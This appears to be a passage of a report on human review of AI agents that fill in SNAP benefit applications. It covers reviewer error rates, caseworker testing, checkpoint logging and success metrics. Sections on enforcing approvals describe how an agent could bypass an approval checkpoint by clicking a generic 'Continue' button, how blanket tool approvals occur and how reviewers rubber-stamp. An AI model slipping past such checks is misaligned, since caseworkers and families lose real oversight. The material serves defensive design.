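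If the agent improves and gets only 0.5% of entries wrong, while the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the reviewer will miss errors in 0.1% of entries and introduce errors into another 0.995%. About 1.1% of entries will be wrong after review, more than twice as many as without it.

Review helps only when it removes more errors than it adds:

*e × d > (1 − e) × f*

For this reviewer, the break-even point is an agent error rate of about 1.2%. In the household illustration, the error rate for inferred fields (10%) is above that point and the rate for copied fields (0.5%) is below it.

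| Fields in the illustration | Average errors before review | Average errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 7 inferred | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 30 copied | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Reviewing only the inferred fields would leave an average of 0.35 errors on the form, while reviewing all 37 fields would leave 0.53. This supports concentrating review on the inferred fields, but the result depends on the assumption that caseworkers wrongly change 1% of correct entries. The rate may be much lower for copied fields, since people seldom retype a phone number for no reason. Reviewing copied fields reduces errors as long as the caseworker wrongly changes fewer than about 1 in 250 correct entries.

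In the Los Angeles results, on the questions where some caseworkers saw wrong suggestions, caseworkers reached the right answer about 20% of the time despite a wrong suggestion and gave a wrong answer 27% of the time despite a correct one. At those rates, their judgment would have improved on the chatbot's answers only if the chatbot was wrong more than 57% of the time. This is an extreme case because the questions were unusually hard, but it is a good reason to measure wrongful changes, which an office could overlook if it counted only the errors that reviewers catch.

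The formula gives every mistake equal weight. A caseworker who corrects a false "No" about homelessness but misspells a street name leaves the number of errors unchanged, yet has probably helped the family. An office could give more weight to fields that affect eligibility or the benefit amount.

### How much a test score can show

A caseworker who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. If the agent gets 5% of entries wrong and the caseworker has a 1% wrongful-change rate, the error rate after review could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.2%.

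A strict pass mark would treat some people unfairly. If the office required reviewers to find 16 out of 20 errors, someone whose true detection rate was exactly 80% would fail 37% of the time, and someone whose rate was 70% would pass 24% of the time. Finding 80 out of 100 errors would narrow the interval to about 71–87%, but with two errors per form, each reviewer would have to check 50 practice applications.

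An office's overall detection rate is much easier to measure than one caseworker's. If 20 caseworkers, the number in Riverside's pilot, each reviewed 20 planted errors and together found 320 of the 400, the 95% confidence interval would be about 76% to 84%. The true interval would be somewhat wider because each person's results tend to be alike. A manager can therefore use a short test to check whether the office's review works and to identify someone who finds only 8 of 20 errors, but not to reliably rank caseworkers with middling scores.

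The same test would give a rough estimate of the caseworker's wrongful-change rate. Ten practice forms, each with 37 agent-filled fields and two planted errors, contain 350 correct entries in total. A caseworker who wrongly changes none of them probably has a rate of about 1% or less. Showing that the rate is below the 1-in-250 limit for copied fields would take more than twice as many correct entries.

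### Takeovers and stops

Nava Labs uses the number of times caseworkers stop the agent or take over from it as a sign of trust and accuracy. The software can record these counts automatically, and a sudden jump after an update would be worth investigating. But caseworkers also need to pause when a client asks a question, so some stops have little to do with the agent's accuracy.

A fall in the count is harder to interpret. IMDA warns that when people rarely reject or change an agent's actions, they may be rubber-stamping them. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 sessions a month to show how the same fall could be a good or bad sign.

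| | March | June, if the agent improved | June, if caseworkers stopped watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a stop or takeover | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Sessions in which the agent needed stopping | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Of those, sessions in which the caseworker stepped in | 16 | 7 | 7 |

In the middle column, caseworkers still step in 7 times out of 8 when they should, compared with only 7 times out of 20 in the last column. A manager who saw only the first row couldn't tell the two columns apart.

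The office needs to know how often the agent should have been stopped. Someone other than the caseworker could find out by watching a random sample of session recordings. The tool could also prompt the caseworker for a reason after each takeover, with choices such as "client question" and "wrong page", so that harmless pauses don't count against the agent.

IMDA also suggests tracking how long people take to review, because very quick reviews may be careless. This fits the coding results in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In a benefits office, though, a long review might just mean that the client was talking. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be less useful, since participants spent more of their time without typing when they fixed a defect. Eye movements and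 heart rate were not reliable signs either.

A practice session can test the fourth skill more directly. The agent would make a mistake, such as opening the wrong person's record, while the caseworker was talking to a mock client. The office would count how often the caseworker stopped the agent before it entered anything, and how often they stopped it when it was working properly.

### What official rules require

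Memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires US federal agencies to provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate their most consequential AI systems. The training should be specific to the system and how operators use it, and each agency decides how often to repeat the training.

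This rule applies to federal agencies, so it doesn't directly bind a county commission or a charity. It covers only "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects, so a drafting agent might fall outside it if an eligibility worker makes the decision. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, but agencies should still follow the practices where they can.

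The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on organizations that use high-risk systems. Under *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. A test can't measure all of this. For example, a caseworker may be competent enough to spot a wrong answer but lack the authority to delay the application. For systems that judge eligibility for benefits, this duty and the Act's rules for developers do not apply until December 2027.

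The Act's broader rule on AI literacy is less strict. According to 9am.works, the amended Article 4 requires organizations to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An introductory course might satisfy that rule without showing that staff can catch an agent's mistakes.

Neither the US memorandum nor these EU provisions set a test or a pass mark, and it is unclear whether any agency has published its own. An office could calculate a pass mark from the error rate it will accept. If the agent gets 5% of entries wrong, reviewers change 1% of correct entries to wrong ones, and the office wants no more than 2% wrong after review, reviewers must catch at least 79% of the agent's errors. If the agent gets 10% wrong instead, they must catch at least 89%.

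### When to test again

A caseworker's good score can go out of date even if their skills haven't changed. M-25-21 calls an update a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations or training misleading. A switch to a new model could meet that definition if the new model makes different kinds of mistakes. If it also makes far fewer, a reviewer who used to improve the forms might start to introduce more errors than they fix.

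IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a review, with lighter checks for small edits to the agent's instructions and fuller ones for a new model. For a benefits office, the triggers should also include a redesigned application form and a change in the program's rules. The retest can be short if the change is narrow. For example, a new question about household members might need only a few practice cases about adult children and roommates.

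Caseworkers may also lose skills they no longer use. IMDA is concerned that agents will take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn, and that employees may not be able to do essential work by hand when the agent breaks down. An office could check for this by having caseworkers complete a practice form without the agent every few months. It would need to give the first test before introducing the agent, to have a baseline for later scores. The interval would be a guess at first, and the office could lengthen it if scores held steady.

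### Applicants who use an agent alone

An office can require its employees to pass a test, but it shouldn't require families to pass one before applying for food assistance. When applicants use an agent without a caseworker, the organization offering it should test whether the agent lets ordinary people find its mistakes.

Volunteers in such a test should use their own household's details, because knowing them is their main advantage over a caseworker. The tool would draft a form with planted errors, and the researchers would discard it afterwards. The group should include people who read little English or rarely use a computer, and the researchers should report their results separately, since a good average could hide failures among the people who most need help.

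Applicants who don't know SNAP's rules might also make incorrect changes. For example, a mother whose son buys his own food might delete him from a form that correctly listed him. The tool could make this less likely by explaining the rule beside the question.

IMDA emphasizes transparency rather than training for members of the public. It suggests telling them what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and perhaps asking them to double-check its information. A warning alone may not achieve much. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that a passing test did not guarantee correct code but still left most of the hidden defects in place.

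The organization can do some of the checking itself. California's AskCA team reviews conversations with its assistant to find errors. Reviewing completed benefits forms would expose far more of people's private lives, so it would be better to fix problems found in testing before the public uses the tool. For example, if many volunteers miss a wrong answer about housing, the agent should ask applicants where they live instead of guessing and relying on them to notice mistakes.

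## How checkpoints are recorded

Practice cases show how well caseworkers review an agent's work in general. If a real family's benefits turn out to be wrong, someone has to find out what the agent proposed on that family's form, what the caseworker saw and how the caseworker answered. The agent's software handles most of this information when it pauses, because it has to save its place and store the answer before continuing. But it may keep the information in a format that only an engineer can use, or delete it within weeks.

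### How an agent pauses and resumes

LangChain and OpenAI both publish toolkits for building agents, and the two pause an agent in much the same way. The language model doesn't type or click anything itself. It produces a request, such as "enter 'No' beside 'Homeless?'", and ordinary software carries it out. A checkpoint holds the request back:

1. The software compares the request with the developer's rules on which actions need approval.
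2. If the action needs approval, the software doesn't carry it out. It saves the agent's state, including the pending request.
3. The software shows the request to a person. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, that person can approve the request, edit it, reject it with feedback or, if the agent asked a question, answer it.
4. The software passes the answer to the paused session, which it finds by an identification code.
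5. The agent continues from the saved state. It carries out the approved or edited action, or receives the reviewer's reason for rejecting it.

The agent's saved state can be stored in a database while the server is off, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. A caseworker could therefore wait a week for a client's pay stub without losing the agent's progress.

### What can go wrong during a pause

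The saved state covers the agent's own data but not the benefits portal. Riverside's remote browser closes after 10 idle minutes, and a portal may also log people out. If a caseworker returns an hour later, the agent's saved state could list 25 completed fields while the portal shows a blank form. Before typing anything, the agent should reopen the portal, read the page and compare it with the answers the caseworker has already approved. LangChain similarly advises developers to re-read outside information after a long pause.

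The form may also change after a caseworker approves an answer. If the caseworker approves "Yes" beside "Homeless?" and the state then rewrites the question as "Do you have somewhere to live?", the same "Yes" means the opposite. An approval should therefore apply only to the exact question the caseworker saw.

LangChain's toolkit restarts interrupted steps, so some steps can run twice. In the illustrative household, one step might add the son to the form and then pause to ask for his wages. When the caseworker answers, the step starts again and could add a second son, making a household of two look like one of three. To prevent this, the developer can have the software check whether the son is already listed, or ask about his wages in a separate step. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's developer forum, a team complained that splitting steps this way "feels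 like ceremony forced by the runtime".

Repeating a step can also make an approval meaningless. If the step uses the model to draft an answer before pausing, it will run the model again on resuming, and the new draft may be different. The software could then apply the caseworker's approval to an answer that nobody has seen.

LangChain warns of another fault that can override a rejection. Developers can write a rule for when an action needs approval, and the software applies the rule again when the agent resumes. Suppose the rule requires approval only if the client's file has no home address. The caseworker rejects the agent's "No" beside "Homeless?", but during the pause a colleague adds an old address to the file. The rule no longer requires approval, so the agent enters "No" anyway.

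The software can also match an answer to the wrong question. If one step asks several questions, LangChain's toolkit matches the answers to them by order. If the step skips the first question when it resumes, the toolkit will use the first answer for the second question. A "Yes" to "Does your son live with you?" might become a "Yes" to "Does he pay you rent?"

Careful programming can prevent all of these faults, but a benefits office can't easily tell whether its vendor has done the work. Staff could use a practice application to find out. They would pause the agent, let the browser close, change something in the client's file, reject an answer and then check every field after the agent resumes.

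### Why the software should enforce the approval

An instruction such as "Always ask before submitting" works only when the model follows it, which is why IMDA prefers controls in the system itself. When the software enforces the approval, it holds the model's request to submit the form until a person agrees, as OpenAI's developer guide explains.

IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable or if no existing rule covers the action. In a benefits office, a prompt left unanswered because the caseworker is away should never count as approval.

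Amazon Web Services' *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example of such rules. One rule lets an agent approve a routine SNAP renewal if it is at least 92% confident and has detected no change in income. A second rule forbids approval if the agent has detected a change, and it overrides any permission. The example is about eligibility decisions, but a form-filling tool could use the same design to permit typing and forbid submission.

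Even enforced rules depend on the facts the software gives them. If the agent leaves out the son, the software may not detect a change in income, so the rule that should send the case to a person never applies.

It can also be hard to tell which action needs approval. An agent that works in a browser may use one general tool for every click, whether the click opens a calendar or submits the form. OpenAI's toolkit lets a reviewer approve all uses of a tool for the rest of a run. With a general browser tool, a caseworker who chose that option at the phone number field could unknowingly approve the final submission.

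Even if submission had its own tool, an agent that could click anywhere on the page could still submit the form without it. To prevent this, the software would have to inspect each click, including those on vaguely labelled buttons such as "Continue", or block the message that the browser sends when it submits a form. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. An office could tell the agent to submit a practice form and see whether it can.

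### What a useful record contains

Suppose the caseworker in the illustration notices the false "No" during the final review and asks the mother where she sleeps. The table uses invented details to show what the office might record.

| What to record | Entry for the corrected field |
|---|---|
| Case and workflow version | Case 0417, SNAP workflow 3.2 |
| Model and instructions | Model A, June version; instructions version 18 |
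| Field | Page 2, "Homeless? Yes/No" |
| Proposed value and source | "No", inferred from a mailing address last updated 14 months ago |
| What the reviewer saw | The question, the proposed "No", the label "inferred" and the mailing address |
| Who answered | D. Ruiz, caseworker, signed in with a work account; the mother supplied the fact |
| When | Shown at 10:42:05 and answered at 10:43:20 on December 1, 2026 |
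| Change and reason | "No" changed to "Yes"; the mother and her son sleep in their car, and the address is a friend's |
| Submitted version | Version 5, with "Yes" in this field; signed by the mother and sent at 11:20 |

The version numbers help the office find other affected families. If it learns that version 18 of the instructions makes the agent misread mailing addresses, it can look up every application the agent drafted with that version.

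The office should save the prompt as the reviewer saw it. A caseworker who sees only "Homeless: No" is less likely to notice that the answer is wrong than one who also sees the mailing address. Without the original prompt, a manager might blame both equally.

The record also has to distinguish the agent's actions from the caseworker's. If the agent uses the caseworker's account on the portal, the portal's logs will probably list the caseworker as the person who typed everything. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular person.

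The copy of the submitted form shows whether the correction reached the state. A repeated step could change "Yes" back to "No" after the caseworker's review. Comparing the approved answers with the form just before submission would catch this, and any difference should require a new approval.

A full record for all 40 fields would be excessive. The office could keep the value, source and version for every field, and record the other details only for checkpoints and changed answers.

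The checkpoint record should also show when things didn't go as planned. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organizational chart does not prove human oversight. The evidence it recommends includes the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For a form-filling agent, this would mean recording rejected actions, takeovers and questions the caseworker skipped, as well as approvals.

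### What the Riverside tool stores

Nava Labs lists six kinds of data in the Form-Filling Assistant's database: user accounts, chats, messages, documents, feedback on messages and suggested edits to documents. None is specifically for approvals, but a message can have several parts, so the chat history may contain the agent's questions and the caseworker's answers.

The tool also uses a remote browser from the company Kernel, which records each session. Kernel describes its recordings as video replays for debugging, auditing and showing users what happened. If a caseworker takes control and corrects a field directly on the portal, the change might appear only in this video.

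Together, the chats and videos probably contain enough to reconstruct many corrections. But someone might have to read the chats and watch the recordings one by one to count how often caseworkers changed the answer to the "Homeless?" question. The description dates from the pilot, so Nava may have added a better record since.

Anyone setting up the tool should also check how people sign in. Users can normally sign in through Google or Microsoft, but Nava Labs includes an optional guest mode that requires no credentials. Guest mode is convenient for testing, but a real office using it would have no reliable way to tell who approved an answer.

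### Records for auditors, appeals and families

Engineers use a detailed trace of a session to find out why an agent failed. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes one that captures changes to each page, clicks, form entries, error messages and the browser's network traffic. An engineer could use this trace to discover that a button had moved and the agent had clicked in the wrong place.

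An auditor comparing 500 applications needs the same few facts about each case rather than 500 such traces. The facts need to be stored so that the auditor can count how many inferred answers caseworkers changed or how many final reviews took less than a minute.

An appeals officer usually needs to know about one disputed answer. Suppose the agency accuses the mother of hiding her son's wages. A record showing that the agent left him out and that nobody asked her who lived with her would support her claim that she didn't knowingly lie. She would probably still have to repay the extra benefits.

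However, the appeals officer may not know that the record exists. The officer would normally look at the state agency's file, while the checkpoint record would be with the county commission or charity that helped the mother apply. The mother should therefore get a plain-language copy when she signs, with a phone number for corrections. It could be as short as "Our software first answered 'No' to 'Homeless?'. You told us that you sleep in your car, so we changed it to 'Yes'."

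A browser recording also leaves out what the caseworker and client say to each other. The video would show "No" changing to "Yes", but not the mother explaining where she slept. Unless the caseworker writes down her explanation, the best evidence for the correction is lost.

### What a logged click proves

A logged approval proves that someone using a particular account clicked "approve" at a particular time, but that person may not have read the answer. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and a log of those approvals would look the same as a log of careful ones.

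Sometimes the person never saw the action. With OpenAI's option to approve every later use of a tool, one click can authorize dozens of actions. The toolkit also lets developers write code that approves some kinds of actions automatically. A record should therefore state whether a person approved the action individually, gave blanket permission earlier or played no part.

A similar problem arises when staff approve work in a separate system, such as a county's case management software. LangChain advises developers to treat the signal that restarts the agent only as a sign that the person has returned. The agent must then check the other system for the decision. Otherwise, a caseworker who reopens the chat to ask a question might accidentally authorize the next step.

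Timing can show that a review was too quick, because nobody can read 40 answers in two seconds. But a five-minute review doesn't show that the caseworker read the answers, since they could have been talking to the client.

The written justification that IMDA suggests for high-risk actions is better evidence of review than a click. But busy caseworkers might type "checked" every time, so it would be better to ask them for a fact the agent hasn't supplied, such as where the family slept last night. A specific answer like "in their car, behind the library" would almost certainly mean the caseworker had asked the family.

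### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight rules will apply to systems that judge eligibility for benefits from December 2027, according to the timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). From then on, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*.

The European Commission's text of Article 26 will require organizations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a page from the law firm Mishcon, gives the same minimum for the companies that supply the systems. These duties may not cover a tool that only drafts applications.

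In the United States, USDA's audit requirement for state SNAP agencies that use AI probably doesn't cover a charity that helps clients apply. The state agency's rules for keeping case files may not apply to recordings held by the charity's software vendor either, so the charity should specify in its contract how long the vendor must keep them.

Six months would be too short for many SNAP disputes, since an agency can claim overpayments going back as far as six years. If the office deleted its checkpoint records after six months, the mother could face an overpayment claim over her son's wages years after the evidence of the agent's mistake was gone.

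Session recordings are often kept for much less time. Cloudflare also rents out remote browsers, and its *Session recording* says that recording is off by default and that recordings are deleted after 30 days. Each recording is limited to two hours, so it might miss the end of a long client meeting.

Keeping every recording for six years would create a serious privacy problem. A video of a SNAP application could show a family's Social Security numbers, income and immigration status, and where they sleep. It might also show another client's file if the agent opened the wrong one.

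A recording can preserve information that the caseworker removed from the form. Google and the Singapore government tested whether an agent filling in social assistance applications would leave out irrelevant personal details, and according to IMDA, it included them in a significant number of cases. If a caseworker deleted a client's unnecessary medical history before submission, the video would still show it.

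OpenAI warns that a paused agent's saved state includes the application's own data, so developers should treat it as stored data and avoid putting secrets there. A family's income could therefore remain in the chat history, the saved state and the recording, and deleting the chat would not necessarily delete the other two copies.

California keeps chats with its AskCA assistant for a shorter time, deleting or anonymizing them after 60 days, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Privacy policy*. The state can keep information from people who help test the assistant, which can include session recordings, for up to two years, according to AskCA. But a SNAP application would be much harder to anonymize because it contains many personal details, which residents don't have to give AskCA.

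A benefits office could keep its short checkpoint records for as long as a dispute is likely, and delete recordings after perhaps 30 days unless someone reports a problem. The checkpoint record doesn't need a Social Security number, because a case number is enough to find the application. The office could also turn off recording on the most sensitive pages. If the caseworker types a Social Security number instead of the agent, the recording could still capture it.

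IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete logs of an agent's failures, so that a vendor or manager can't hide them. That makes sense for the checkpoint record, where staff should add a correction as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Applying the same rule to videos could keep the family's most sensitive information in storage indefinitely because the agent made a mistake. In most cases the office could copy the relevant facts into the checkpoint record and then delete the video.

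## How workflow success rates are measured

An office can use good checkpoint records to count how many applications came out right, but it first has to decide what "right" means. Suppose nobody corrects the two errors on the illustrative household's form, the false "No" beside "Homeless?" and the missing son. The family could get the wrong benefit as a result. But a vendor could still report 95% accuracy because the agent filled in 38 of the 40 fields correctly, and a manager could count the form as a success because it reached the agency.

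### From a correct field to a correct decision

An office could measure success at five points, and the illustrative form passes at some and fails at others.

| Measure | What counts as success | The form with both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Field accuracy | Each correct answer | 95% |
| Fully correct draft | A form with no wrong answers | Failure |
| Submission | A signed form that reaches the agency | Success |
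| Acceptance by the agency | A form that the agency agrees to process | Success |
| Correct benefit decision | The right eligibility decision and the right amount | Failure, unless the interview uncovers the errors |

Acceptance of an application is weak evidence that the agent drafted it well, since a SNAP household can file with only a name, an address and a signature. Approval is also a misleading measure. An agency might approve a family for too much money because the form left out a son's wages, and it should deny an accurate application from a family whose income is too high. If an office counted approvals as successes, its agent could get a higher success rate by omitting income.

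The benefit decision matters most to the family, but it is a poor measure of the agent's own performance because an eligibility worker might fix a bad draft during the interview or mishandle a good one. The decision can also take weeks, and the office that helped with the form may never learn the result unless the client calls.

A reasonable target for a drafting tool is a signed form that reaches the agency with every answer correct. The workflow success rate is then the share of started workflows that end this way. The office can follow up on benefit decisions separately to find out whether correct forms lead to correct benefits.

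### Writing the grading rules first

Nava Labs advises teams to write down what counts as a pass and a fail before they build the agent. Otherwise they may adjust the standard to fit the results. For example, a developer who sees that the agent answered "No" to "Homeless?" for a homeless family might call the answer fair because the file has a mailing address. If the rules already require answers to match the family's actual circumstances, the developer would have to count it as an error.

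The rules also have to settle cases where people could reasonably disagree. For example, an office might decide that:

- "Street" and "St." both pass
- when the records don't contain an answer, asking the mother passes and a lucky guess fails
- a true but unnecessary detail, such as her medical history, fails
- a form filed early with some blanks passes if the missing answers arrive by the agency's deadline

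Lucky guesses count as failures because an agent that guesses correctly for one family will probably guess wrongly for another. For similar reasons, IMDA recommends testing the agent's whole workflow, including whether it used the right tools and asked for approval when it should have. Under such a test, an agent that completed a form perfectly but opened another client's file in the process would fail.

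Automated grading can introduce errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five public tests had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grading software rejected its answer, and in the other 7 the task was broken. The researchers looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often bad work passes.

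The grading software made no detected mistakes when grading 24 attempts at WorkArena, a test that checks the records and fields an agent leaves in business software. Checking a benefits form against known answers is similar, so software could probably grade most of the form. But 24 attempts are too few to rule out an error rate of around 10%, and a person should still read a sample of the failures.

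In one of the broken tasks, a CAPTCHA stopped the agent from searching the web. Researchers comparing agents can reasonably exclude this task, but a benefits office should count it as a failure, because when a CAPTCHA blocks an application, the family still hasn't applied for benefits.

### Giving serious errors more weight

A simple error count gives a wrong preferred language the same weight as a missing household member. In the invented example below, an office tests two versions of an agent on the same 100 forms, each with 40 fields.

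| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, such as a misspelled street | 40 | 6 |
| Missing household members | 0 | 6 |
| Field accuracy | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Fully correct forms, if no form has two errors | 60 | 88 |
| Weighted errors, if a missing person counts as 20 minor errors | 40 | 126 |

Version B scores better on field accuracy and on fully correct forms, but it would probably do more harm to families. However, it would also have the better weighted score if a missing person counted as fewer than about 5.7 minor errors.

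The office should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it sees any results. It could base the weights on how much money a family would permanently lose from each kind. It should also report the number of serious errors separately, because 120 misspelled street names and six omitted household members can produce the same weighted score.

### One pilot, three success rates

Even with agreed grading rules, the reported success rate depends on which applications the office counts. In a hypothetical pilot, caseworkers start 100 sessions with the agent and submit 90 applications, 15 of them after a takeover. Eighty-four of the 90 are correct, including 70 that needed no takeover.

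| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many submitted applications were correct? | 84 of 90 | 93% |
| How many sessions ended in a correct application? | 84 of 100 | 84% |
| How many did so without a takeover? | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The 93%, 84% and 70% figures are all accurate. The 93% figure excludes ten clients who started an application but didn't submit one. The 84% figure is the workflow success rate and best reflects what happened to clients. It includes 14 correct applications that needed a caseworker to intervene, so the 70% figure is also useful to a manager planning staff time.

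Some of the ten unfinished sessions may not be failures. If four clients decided not to apply after learning more about the program, the office could reasonably exclude their sessions, which would raise the success rate from 84% to about 88% (84 of 96). But anyone who sorts unfinished sessions after the pilot will be tempted to find reasons to exclude them. The office should list the valid reasons for exclusion before the pilot and publish how many sessions it excluded.

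The choice of clients can also inflate the success rate. Suppose the same office had 140 clients who wanted to apply, and caseworkers filled in the 40 most complicated forms by hand. The agent would have produced correct applications for only 60% of all clients. Keeping hard cases away from the agent may be sensible, but an office that later gave it every case shouldn't expect the rate to stay at 84%.

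*RSIAgent* (2026) tested an agent on 82 of the 108 tasks in a computer-use test, because those 82 work without an internet connection. It scored one task as zero because the task failed during setup. Dropping that task would have changed the score by about one percentage point at most, but in a pilot with 20 applications, dropping one could change the success rate by five points.

### How small error rates add up over 40 fields

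The share of forms that are fully correct can be much lower than the share of fields that are correct, because each additional field is another chance for error. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that a whole draft is correct is the product of the chances that each field is correct.

For the illustrative household, assume the agent gets each of the 30 copied fields right 99.9% of the time and each of the 7 inferred fields right 95% of the time. The mother's 3 answers are each right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole draft is correct is:

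*0.999³⁰ × 0.95⁷ × 0.99³ = 0.970 × 0.698 × 0.970 ≈ 0.66*

About 66% of drafts would have no errors, although about 99% of individual fields would be right. These assumptions are more favorable to the agent than the earlier examples, in which 10% of inferred fields and 0.5% of copied fields were wrong. At those error rates, only about 40% of drafts would have no errors.

Inferred fields cause most of the failures. Making all 30 copied fields perfect would raise the workflow success rate from 66% to only 68%, while making the 7 inferred fields perfect would raise it to 94%.

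A checkpoint that catches 80% of the errors in the inferred fields would cut each field's error rate from 5% to 1%. If the caseworker doesn't introduce any new errors, the result is:

*0.999³⁰ × 0.99⁷ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.88*

The checkpoint would therefore raise the share of fully correct drafts from about 66% to about 88%. Field accuracy would rise much less, from 99.0% to 99.7%, so an office that tracked only field accuracy might conclude that the checkpoint wasn't worth the trouble.

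If an agent is 99% accurate on each field, about 67% of its 40-field forms would be fully correct, but only 37% of its 100-field forms. To get 95% of 40-field forms fully correct, it would need about 99.87% accuracy on each field.

### When errors are not independent

Errors on a real form often come in groups, as with the missing son and his wages. In an extreme version of the example, all 7 inferred fields are wrong together on 5% of forms and right together on the rest. Field accuracy would still be 99%, but about 89% of drafts would be fully correct instead of 66%. The forms with errors in those fields would be much worse, with seven wrong answers each.

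Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CLAIRE*, tested several ways of filling in healthcare forms with made-up data and found that errors clustered in some forms. One method, which filled in each form in a single step, got 94.1% of fields right but only 51.8% of whole forms. It also completed 51.8% of the follow-up questions that appear only after certain answers. The matching figures suggest that it usually failed on forms with a follow-up question and succeeded on the others. SNAP forms can also have such questions, for example about the income of another household member the applicant lists.

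Errors can also be concentrated among the same kinds of families. Suppose 5% of an office's clients are homeless but have a mailing address, and the agent answers "No" to "Homeless?" for all of them. If it gets everyone else right, its accuracy on that field is 95%, the same as in the calculation, but the illustrative mother has no chance of a correct answer.

The checkpoint might not help her either, because the 80% is an average. A caseworker could catch every error in the other six inferred fields and none in the homelessness field. About 89% of drafts would then be fully correct, slightly better than in the calculation, but every homeless client would still have a wrong form. An office should break down its results by housing situation, household type, and anything else that might lead the agent to make errors.

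### Succeeding every time

An agent may fill in a form correctly in a demonstration and get the same form wrong an hour later. pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of *k* repeated attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with their agent benchmark τ-bench, and researchers now use it widely. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row:

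*0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43*

pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. That would be useful if someone could pick out the correct draft from eight, but a caseworker who has to check eight drafts might as well fill in the form by hand.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate:

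*pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* all succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and 9 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials of a task. Its estimated pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all of eight trials, is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is too pessimistic because an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. With only ten trials of one task, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so it is useful only when researchers average it over many tasks.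 Eight users would also have eight different applications, while pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same one.

The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. An agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 of 43% if it has a 90% chance of success on every application, but a pass^8 of 90% if it always succeeds on nine applications out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

Real agents are somewhere in between. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of agents on OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%, so its results varied between attempts on roughly 42% of tasks.

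In a separate set of three attempts at each task, the same agent had an average success rate of 57.6% and succeeded all three times on 45.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded all three times on only 19% of them.

Intermittent failures and consistent ones need different remedies. One well-chosen practice case will reveal that an agent always misreads a mailing address, but if the agent misreads it one time in ten, it will probably pass, and the mistake will turn up later on a real family's form. This is a good reason to run each practice case several times, as IMDA recommends. IMDA also suggests making small changes between runs. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%.

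Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what a successful result required, the GPT-5 agent's three-out-of-three success rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Part of that gain may have come from revealing how the tasks were graded, because the researchers took the clarifications from the grading software. But an office could do something similar by giving the agent SNAP's exact definitions of "homeless" and "household".

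Some failures persist when the agent tries again. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, gave agents three attempts at each task. On the tasks labelled "divert", the best agent succeeded on all three attempts for 11% of tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did so for none.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in outcomes from consistency in the steps taken and the resources used. Two runs could produce the same correct SNAP form, one in five minutes and the other after 20 minutes of aimless navigation through the portal. An auditor would find the second run harder to follow, and the client might leave before it finished.

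### What the latest tests show about forms and computers

*FormGym* (2025) reported near-zero accuracy for basic form-filling agents, mainly because the agents couldn't put answers in the right place on the page. Newer agents operate screens much better and now struggle more with keeping track of a long task.

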